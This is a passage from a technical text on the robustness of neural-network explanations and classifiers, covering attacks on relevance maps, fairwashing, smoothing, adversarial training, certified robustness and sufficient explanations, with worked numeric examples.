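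Random noise also affected the maps. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This held for all three methods they tested: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes relevance back through the layers. The noise mostly reshuffled pixels locally and left the overall shape of the map intact, so the maps looked less damaged than that percentage suggests. The deliberate changes, however, moved the highlighted area itself. Integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb.

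Explanations that point to training examples had the same weakness. *Influence functions* estimate which training images affected a prediction most. For a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers, deliberately altering the input image replaced, on average, three of the five most influential training images. After one sunflower image was altered, its most influential training images were roses, although the network had become more confident that it showed a sunflower.

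Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of this instability:

instability at *x* = the largest value of (distance between the explanations) / (distance between the inputs), comparing *x* with every input close to it

This is zero for the gradient map of a linear model. For the two inputs above, the gradients differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is 250. Choosing inputs closer to the switch would increase the ratio without limit. The measured instability of a ReLU network's gradient map therefore depends partly on how thoroughly a program searches.

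Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. LIME and SHAP still proved less stable than the gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability probably came from its random sampling. But randomness can't explain why the gradient map for a photograph of a bull mastiff looked remarkably different after a tiny change to the image, which moved the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

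### Why a gradient can turn so quickly

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new map in advance. They took the map of one image as the target and searched for a slightly altered version of another image that minimised

(distance from its map to the target)² + γ · (change in the network's output)²

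where γ sets how much the second term counts. A photograph of a dog received the map of a cat this way. For another image, the map displayed a sentence stating that someone had manipulated the explanation. The researchers repeated the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The network's classification never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001.

They give a geometric explanation for why this works. The inputs with a given output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The more sharply the contour bends, the faster the gradient turns as you move along it. On a circular contour with a radius of 10, moving a distance of 1 turns the gradient by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. If the radius is 0.5, moving the same distance turns it by 2 radians, about 115 degrees.

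*Curvature* is the rate of turning, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most

largest curvature × distance along the contour

In a ReLU network, the contours consist of flat pieces that meet at corners, where the curvature is infinite. The small network has a corner wherever *z*₁ = 0 and *a* is positive, and the gradient turns by 45 degrees there.

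Dombrowski and colleagues suggest rounding off these corners. They replace max(0, *z*) with *softplus*, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(β*z*)), a smooth curve that bends more gently as β gets smaller. Their limit on how much the gradient's direction can change is proportional to β. They compute the map on a softplus copy of the network with β around 1 and keep the original network for predictions. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and attacks aimed at the smoothed maps were much less effective.

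SmoothGrad, an older method, has a similar effect. It averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input, typically 10 to 50. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast the maps from SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change as the input changes. The limit halves when the spread of the noise doubles, and it doesn't grow with the number of input features.

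### Models built to have innocuous explanations

Someone who controls the model can manipulate its explanations without touching the inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use the example of a bank that scores loan applicants like this, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women:

score = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

The weights reveal the discrimination. But if tax is always 40% of income, then 0.4 · income − tax is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this amount without changing any decision:

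score = 0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · tax

Gender now has less than 0.1% of the total weight, so a gradient map suggests that the bank considers only money.

Correlated features in the pneumonia data happened to let equally accurate models have contradictory graphs. Anders and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of classifiers, a second model can match the first on all the data while its gradient map closely resembles a map chosen in advance. This is possible because real data usually vary in far fewer directions than the inputs could. Training fixes the model's behaviour only along those directions, so the gradient in all other directions can be almost anything.

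The proposed repair keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the bank's model, this leaves weights of 0.9 for gender, about 0.09 for income and about 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. The repair is harder to apply to photographs, because someone first has to estimate the directions in which realistic photographs vary.

A test of the model's behaviour would also expose the bank. If a clerk enters a tax figure that is wrong by 0.002, the score shifts by 2, more than the difference of 1.8 between a man and a woman with the same income. A rule that small errors in any input must have small effects would exclude this model, even if nobody looked at an explanation.

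### Making the gradient constant over a known distance

Smoothing the map leaves the network as irregular as before. Lee and colleagues, in their paper on locally linear networks, instead changed the network to keep the gradient the same over a larger region. They started from the radius introduced earlier, which is the smallest value, over all units, of |*z*| divided by the length of the unit's gradient.

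At (2, 1) in the small network, the first unit has |*z*₁| = 2 and a gradient of (3, −4), with length 5, so the distance to its switch is 2/5 = 0.4. The second unit has |*z*₂| = 2 and a gradient of length 1, so its distance is 2. The gradient of the output, and therefore the gradient map, stays at (4, −4) everywhere within 0.4 of (2, 1).

Suppose that the network answers "yes" when its output is above 3. The output at (2, 1) is 4, and the gradient (4, −4) has length √32, or about 5.66. A move of 1/5.66, or about 0.18, is enough to bring the output down to 3, at *a* = 1.875 and *b* = 1.125. The answer can therefore change well inside the region where the explanation is constant. The reverse can happen elsewhere in the same network:

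| Input | Output | Gradient is constant within | Answer is constant within |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4.00, "yes" | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| (1.77, 1.32) | 1.80, "no" | 0.006 | 0.21 |

A robust prediction can therefore have a very unstable explanation.

Training can enlarge the region, but rewarding the radius directly works badly because only the unit nearest to switching affects it. Lee and colleagues instead penalise many units at once. The penalty for each unit is

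(length of the unit's gradient)² + *C* · max(0, 1 − |*z*|)

where *C* sets the balance between the terms. The first term makes the unit respond more slowly to changes in the input, and the second pushes *z* at least 1 away from zero, where the unit would switch. Neither term uses the correct labels.

| Network for handwritten digits | Accuracy | Median radius | Linear regions containing the 10,000 test images |
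|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With the penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With a larger *C* | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

The median radius grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy at this precision, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. In the ordinary network, no two test images shared a region, so the linear formula for one image didn't apply to any other. Even with the penalty, very few images shared a region. An approximate version of the penalty made each training step take a little over twice as long.

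The method helped much less on larger images. For colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, the radius took too much computation to calculate, so Lee and colleagues searched for nearby images with very different gradients, which measures stability without proving it. The median of the largest changes they found was 6% lower than in an ordinary network, and accuracy was practically the same.

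### Networks that compute their own explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made the explanation part of the prediction in their *self-explaining networks*, which have the form

*f*(*x*) = θ₁(*x*) · *h*₁(*x*) + … + θₖ(*x*) · *h*ₖ(*x*)

Each *h* measures how strongly a concept, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit, is present. Each θ is the weight of one concept, which another part of the network recomputes for every input. The explanation consists of the concepts and their weights, and the network uses the same numbers to make its prediction.

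The form alone guarantees very little. The function *x*² also has this form, with *x* as both the concept and its weight. At *x* = 3 the weight is 3, which suggests that raising *x* by 0.1 would add 0.3, but it adds 0.61. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty for the gap between the network's true gradient and the gradient it would have if its weights were constant. For *x*² at *x* = 3, the true gradient is 6 and the gradient with a constant weight is 3, so the gap is 3.

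They evaluated the explanations against the three requirements they set for all explanations. For explicitness, they used only a few concepts and illustrated each with the training images that activated it most. To measure faithfulness, they set one weight at a time to zero and checked whether the drop in the predicted probability matched the concept's relevance. They measured stability with a version of the ratio above, dividing the change in the weights by the change in the concepts.

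The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. The explanations were also much more stable than those of seven other methods, including LIME and SHAP.

But the penalty protects only the weights. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the concepts. They altered an image of a 9 so that its concepts resembled those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and the weights barely changed. The concepts of an altered image were generally closer to those of a different digit than an ordinary image's concepts are to those of the nearest example of its own digit. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is about ten times the limit Ghorbani and colleagues set for photographs if pixel values run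 from 0 to 1.

The stability ratio can't detect this attack because it divides by the change in the concepts, so a bigger change makes the ratio smaller. Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network with constant weights, whose concepts are distances to typical examples of each digit. Its ratio is always zero, a perfect score, but they produced a 2 that the network classified correctly even though the nearest typical example was a 0. People read the concepts as well as the weights, so a specification for stable explanations has to cover both.

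### What a relevance score can't settle

Even a perfectly stable score may not answer a person's question. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are *complete* and *linear*. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. In a linear method, the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

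Two models with a single input show the difficulty:

model A = *x*  model B = 4 · max(0, *x*) − 6 · max(0, *x* − 1)

Models A and B both output 0 at *x* = 0 and 2 at *x* = 2. With *x* = 0 as the baseline, any complete method must give *x* a relevance score of 2 in both models. But near *x* = 2, A's output rises by 1 for each unit increase in *x*, while B's falls by 2. A rejected applicant who wants a higher output should raise *x* in A and lower it in B, but can't tell which to do from the relevance score.

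Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can also happen with many inputs. A sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model for every combination of a feature's relevance score and its local behaviour. Someone who has only the score can therefore do no better than guess whether the output rises or falls with the feature.

The theorem is less damaging to relevance maps than its title suggests. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and would be 1 for model A and −2 for model B. Anyone who can run the model can also increase *x* slightly and see whether the output rises or falls. In a linear model, the score and the feature's distance from the baseline are enough to determine this. The theorem also doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B. Integrated gradients and SHAP still divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among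 the features, but it's a mistake to read their scores as advice about what to change.

Separate scores for each feature can also fail on simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for such scores on functions with a single group of correlated features. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when two features are both present, removing either or both lowers the output by 1. A score of 1 for each feature would wrongly imply that removing both lowers the output by 2. The paper also proves that scores for groups of features can avoid this problem. In this example, a single score of 1 for the pair would be correct.

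### When an unstable map is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues don't think their attacks show that the explanation methods are broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the change. If the two maps differ, it is because the network's sensitivity differs between the two inputs.

Smoothing can hide this. In the small network, averaging the gradients on the two sides of the switch gives (2.5, −2), a gradient the network doesn't have anywhere. The average is a fair summary of a neighbourhood, but an engineer who saw only the average wouldn't know that *b* has an effect on only one side.

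Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue, in their paper on robustness, that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters only for some images. But if the goal is to learn about the thing being modelled, the explanation should show the influences that the network uses consistently, and so may have to be more stable than the network. This is sensible as long as readers know which kind of map they are looking at, because a smoothed map can make an erratic network seem dependable.

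Stability is also a poor substitute for accuracy, since a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on simple models whose true relevance scores the researchers could calculate. LIME's explanations were the least stable but the closest to the true scores.

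If the instability comes from the network, I think it is better to change the network than to smooth its maps. Lee and colleagues did this by penalising units close to switching. Training a network to resist small perturbations can also change its gradients. When nobody can retrain the network, software can at least report how much the map varies across nearby inputs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, present a way to certify a map for an existing network. They label each pixel in the map important or unimportant and smooth the result over random noise. They then certify individual pixels, which means that, with high probability, no change to the image below a stated size can alter those pixels' labels. Their technique works with any explanation method, and they tested it with 12 methods on 5 image classifiers.

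The certificates protect readers against the attacks of Ghorbani and of Dombrowski, but they apply only to the smoothed map. Anani and colleagues separately measure whether the network depends on the highlighted pixels, but they don't prove that it does. Proving it would require a guarantee about the prediction itself, such as one that the answer stays the same as long as the highlighted pixels don't change.

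## Image classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

If no small change to a photograph alters a network's answer, users have a guarantee about the prediction, even if the relevance map changes. The two main methods are adversarial training, which produces networks that withstand the attacks people have tried on them, and randomized smoothing, which produces a robustness certificate for each image. Neither method requires anyone to understand the network. But the gradients of robust networks often look much more sensible than those of ordinary ones, so functional transparency may sometimes bring some interpretability.

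### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the average *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. *Adversarial training* lowers a different average:

the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause

Training might allow any change that moves each pixel value by at most a fixed limit. At every step, a program searches for the allowed change that most increases the loss on each image, then updates the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

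In a linear model, we can find the worst change by hand. The score 3*a* − 4*b* + 5 is 7 at (2, 1). If each input may move by up to 0.5, the worst change lowers *a* and raises *b* by 0.5, which reduces the score by 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. Adversarial training therefore uses a score of 3.5 instead of 7. The reduction is proportional to the total size of the weights, so the training favours smaller weights.

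For a deep network, the program has to search for the most harmful change to the image. It repeatedly moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, pulling the image back if the total change exceeds the limit. This search can miss a worse change, so it measures robustness but doesn't prove it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the most anyone can say about such a network is that a specific attack failed. Many earlier defences seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack.

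### A certificate from noisy copies

*Randomized smoothing* replaces the search with a vote. Software makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs a classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The vote defines a new classifier, the *smoothed classifier*, which receives the certificate.

Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image closer than

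*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability *p*. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation of that size could change one pixel value by 163, or 1,000 pixel values by 5 each.

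The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary between two labels. Suppose the image lies 0.64 from such a boundary, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. The noise then carries 10% of copies across it. If an attacker moves the image 0.64 towards the boundary, the votes split evenly. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier with the same 90% share could lose the vote after a smaller move.

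A linear score is the worst case that the certificate allows for, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. The point (2, 1) lies 1.4 from the boundary of the score above. With σ = 0.5, that is 2.8 standard deviations, so 99.7% of the noisy copies are classified "yes" and the formula gives 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4.

Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and capped the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%. If 90,000 copies get the winning label, the software uses a cautious value of about 0.897 for *p*A, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, which is weaker than a strict proof but much stronger evidence than a failed attack.

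The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier. Certifying an image only requires running the classifier on noisy copies, whereas Reluplex needed every weight. A limited number of trials is enough because each vote depends on the classifier's answers throughout the region around an image, and the regions around two nearby images largely overlap. A small change to the image therefore can't change the vote much.

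The certificate doesn't protect the original classifier, which an attacker may still fool easily if someone uses it without the vote.

### How much smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues certified 500 photographs from ImageNet, using a separate classifier for each noise level:

| Certified distance | Noise (σ) | Correct and certified at that distance | Correct, with or without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
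| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger certificates but also hides details that the classifier needs, so accuracy falls. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. At the lowest noise level, a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

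These figures show the tradeoff in 2019, when smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Verifiers that analyze the weights have since improved, as the 2026 verification competition showed.

### Gradients that look right

The gradient map of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the maps of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In the adversarially trained networks, the largest gradients followed edges and other features that a person would notice. The researchers only rescaled the values and clipped extreme ones, so the difference didn't come from elaborate processing.

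The researchers also let attacks alter images far beyond the limit used in training. For small colour photographs, they allowed a distance of 4.7 from the original, compared with about 0.31 in training. The images that fooled the ordinary networks still looked like noisy versions of the originals. Those that fooled the robust networks visibly resembled another class, and people could often mistake them for real examples of it. Blending an original with its altered version produced a plausible transition from one class to the other.

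Tsipras and colleagues attribute this to the choice of perturbations. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, and adversarial training makes the network ignore them too, which brings it a little closer to human vision. They note that Ross and Doshi-Velez obtained similar gradients without adversarial training, by directly penalising large ones. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, which gives the gradient of a smoothed model. Adding noise therefore makes the map clearer as well as making a robustness certificate possible.

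Other researchers have described the difference more precisely. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) summarises earlier work in which explanations of adversarially trained networks followed the overall shape of an object, while those of ordinary networks depended more on texture. Etmann and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a theoretical justification for the link, according to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). (A saliency map is another name for a relevance map.)

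The 2026 paper also cites a less favourable finding from the same year, that adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable when the input changed but could make them less stable relative to changes in the output. One possible reason is that a robust network's output changes so little that even a modest change in the map is large by comparison.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

Gradients from ordinary networks may look like noise, unlike those from robust networks, because ordinary networks rely on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a *feature* as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is *useful* if its value tends to agree with the correct label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst allowed change to the image.

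The shape of a cat's ears is probably a robust feature. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels may be just as useful for classification, but a change too small to see can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favour ear shape over the pattern.

In one experiment, the researchers altered photographs so slightly that they looked the same to people, but an ordinary network gave them a different label. For example, it might label a photograph of a dog "cat". The researchers built a training set from the altered photographs and the network's new labels, which looked wrong to people. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

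| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animals into broad classes.

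The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that relies on what people see will call real dogs cats and be wrong almost every time. But the new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. The invisible alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help predict their labels.

A second experiment removed such patterns. The researchers started from unrelated images and changed the pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded almost as it did to the training images. An ordinary network trained on these altered images was accurate and considerably more robust on the original test set. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

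Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on these features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. A faithful map has to include the faint patterns, which look like noise, so cleaning up the map removes part of what the network uses. Getting an explanation that is both readable and faithful requires training a different network, which is also how the toxicity experiment obtained its compact trees.

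### How far the argument goes

The experiments convinced some initial sceptics. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups published commentaries on them in the journal *Distill*, and even doubtful commentators replicated and extended the findings.

Invisible features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't exploit such features and can't teach a new network anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the test of usefulness, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of training. Its title implies that the invisible patterns don't qualify. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that another cause is superposition,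 in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

The accuracy figures are also not enough evidence that fragile patterns are unreadable. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the patterns are predictive and easy to reverse, but they didn't test whether people could learn to recognise them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images. Perhaps some of the patterns would make sense to people if software magnified them.

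### Sensitivity that serves no purpose

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer another explanation of the clearer gradients in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers call this part the *data manifold*. Most changes to a photograph's pixels, such as random speckle, move it off the manifold. Ordinary training does little to constrain a network's behavior there, which also allowed the bank to disguise its loan model.

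A two-input example shows how robust training can help. Suppose that *b* is zero in all the data and a network has learned

score = 4*a* + 3*b*

The gradient is (4, 3), and its squared length is 16 + 9 = 25. The weight on *b* accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of that total, although it has no effect on any real input. If we add small random noise to both inputs, the noise in *b* also causes 36% of the average squared change in the score. Srinivas and colleagues prove that these two shares are always equal for very small noise. A network is therefore insensitive to changes off the manifold exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

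Robust training penalises both weights. Reducing the weight of 3 to zero does not lower accuracy, so training can do that first. Reducing the weight of 4 makes the predictions worse, so training will reduce it only if the penalty is strong enough.

Even some realistic changes to a photograph, such as a different background behind a cat, are irrelevant to its label. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of an image the *signal* and prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier involves only the signal. They propose, without proving it, that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they involve only the signal.

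The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with three robust training methods at many strengths. As the strength increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

The researchers judged the gradients by comparing them with those of a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level, then declined as robustness increased further. Training a network to be as robust as possible may therefore make its gradients less meaningful as well as its predictions less accurate.

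This account does not fit easily with that of Ilyas and colleagues. If robust training mainly removes sensitivity off the manifold, the explanation becomes clearer and the network loses nothing useful. If it removes faint but predictive patterns, the explanation becomes clearer but the network becomes less accurate. Both could happen at different strengths of training, which would match the rise and fall that Srinivas and colleagues observed. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training acts off the manifold first, and that the diffusion model only approximates the best possible classifier.

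### Whether the gradients mark the right pixels

A gradient map can look convincing without marking the pixels that matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested gradient maps without relying on how they look. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then made one training set that kept only the top-ranked pixels, say the top 10%, and another that kept only the bottom 10%. If the gradients mark useful pixels, a new network should learn more from the first set than from the second.

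Ordinary residual networks (a common type of deep image network) showed the reverse on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. Whenever the sets kept less than 40% of the pixels, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. The adversarially trained networks passed the test reasonably well, and training against larger perturbations increased the advantage of the pixels with the largest gradients.

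The test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which only a known part of each image indicated the label. One half of the image, top or bottom at random, contained a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other half contained a square patch that was the same for both labels. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted the patch as well as the digit, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

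When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients were correct too. Shah and colleagues infer that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. They call this *feature leakage*.

A simplified version of their setting shows how robustness can prevent it. Suppose an input has five slots. One contains the label, +1 or −1, and the others contain 0, so the sum of the slots always equals the label. At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the gradient of this sum is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which gives the four empty slots the same weight as the full one. An attacker who can lower each slot by 0.35 can reduce the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the predicted label.

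A second model ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5 and doubles the amount by which other values exceed those limits. At the same input, its score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. After the attack, the first slot contributes 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3 and the others contribute nothing, so the label stays the same. Its gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is nonzero only in the slot that contains the signal. In the researchers' own experiment, ordinary networks spread the gradient equally over five such slots, while networks trained against changes of 0.35 concentrated it on the correct one. How adversarial training achieves this in larger networks remains an open question.

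These results count against gradient maps of ordinary networks, but they support the claim that robust networks have more informative gradient maps. They are stronger evidence than the pictures because they don't depend on anyone judging whether a map looks sensible.

### Whether people gain anything

Most of the evidence about people is indirect. Tsipras and colleagues judged the maps by eye and described this part of their work as only exploratory, Srinivas and colleagues measured similarity with software that tends to agree with human judgments, and Shah and colleagues retrained networks. None of the three groups asked people to use a robust network's gradients for a task. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on robustness, noted that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rested mostly on visualisations, and called for an in-depth study.

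In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict how a classifier would label images, including some that it got wrong. Relevance maps and example images both helped people catch errors, and the maps helped more. Showing both didn't add the two benefits together. A similar task could be used to test whether a robust network's maps help more than an ordinary network's. This study didn't test that, because it compared kinds of explanation.

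A direct test would give two groups the same task, showing one group maps from a robust network and the other maps from an equally accurate ordinary network. It isn't obvious which group would do better, because Folke and colleagues had found earlier that people tend to assume an AI makes decisions as they do. A map that follows an animal's outline could reinforce this assumption even when the network is about to make a mistake, much as visible weights distracted people from the overpriced apartments.

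Researchers often explain an individual unit by synthesising an image that activates it strongly. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, cites a finding that natural images can help people predict a unit's responses better than synthesised ones. An image that follows a robust network's gradients may be attractive for the same reasons as a synthesised one, without being the best guide to what the network will do.

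The link may also be specific to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that robust features in other kinds of data don't match patterns people perceive as they do in images, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. This would follow from Tsipras and colleagues' explanation. People ignore tiny changes in brightness when they look at an image, but it is much less clear which small changes they would ignore in a molecule or a loan application.

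### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

Robust image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when they had few training images, especially for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added training images, and on full datasets, stronger adversarial training lowered accuracy more.

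They prove that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, using an artificial task with labels +1 and −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, each mostly noise but leaning slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features, each might have a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average across all of them then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

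An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 shifts their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so the sign of the mean is wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature withstands any change smaller than 1, but a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time.

No cleverer classifier can escape the problem:

1. To be right 99% of the time, a classifier can be wrong on at most 1% of all cases.
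2. The first feature is misleading in 5% of cases, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those.
3. In the other 95% of cases, the attacker reverses the weak features. Each attacked case then looks exactly like an unattacked case with the opposite label and a misleading first feature.
4. The classifier will therefore follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the attacked cases too, and will be wrong. It is right in at most one-fifth of 95%, or 19%.

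If the required accuracy is 96% instead of 99%, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. More data doesn't help, because the task itself creates the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. According to its fitted curve for the largest change to any pixel, fooling a model with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the change needed at 60%. The paper suggests that models need more sensitivity to tell similar dog breeds apart, and that attackers can exploit this sensitivity. But none of this shows how much accuracy a network must lose when it is trained to be robust.

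### Whether the loss is necessary

The theorem applies only if the robust feature is imperfect. If that feature always equalled the label, a classifier could use it alone and be fully accurate and robust. Ordinary training might still produce a fragile classifier, since it does not select for robustness among equally accurate solutions. Ilyas and colleagues describe such a task, in which the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the training method, because only robust training finds the classifier that is perfect in both respects.

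A shortage of data could also explain some of the loss in accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues cite earlier work showing that robust training may need more examples than ordinary training. In their own experiments, the robust networks fell behind the ordinary ones as the number of training images grew, which doesn't support the simplest version of this explanation. But even the full datasets may have been far too small.

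The results of Srinivas and colleagues suggest that asking for too much robustness is a third source of loss. Standard methods penalise sensitivity in every direction, including directions where a change should alter the answer. The researchers propose that a network should be no more robust than the best possible classifier. This is a sensible principle, but nobody has such a classifier to use for comparison.

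People recognise a dog from features that survive small changes to the pixels, which suggests that robust networks needn't lose much accuracy on such tasks. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks have beaten people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is probably largest where the correct label depends on faint detail. A user who wants the most accurate predictions in those cases may have to accept a network that is easier to fool and harder to explain.

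## Explanations that come with a proof

A robustness certificate covers small changes to every pixel at once, but it doesn't single out any of them. A *sufficient explanation* does. It is a set of input features which, held at their current values, keeps the prediction the same whatever the other features do within a stated range. In symbols, a set *S* is a sufficient explanation for the input *x* if

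*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in the range that agrees with *x* on all the features in *S*

A verifier checks whether a set of features meets this condition. If the proof succeeds, the explanation gives the reader a list of features and the user a guarantee about the model's behaviour, so it seems to meet both goals.

The set of all features always meets the condition, so it is useless as an explanation. Researchers look for small sets instead, and they define "small" in two ways.

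### Two explanations for one decision

Take three inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and a model that answers "yes" when this score is zero or above:

score = 3*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* − 3

If all three inputs are 1, the score is 4 and the answer is "yes". Every weight is positive, so the worst case for any set is that all the inputs outside it drop to 0:

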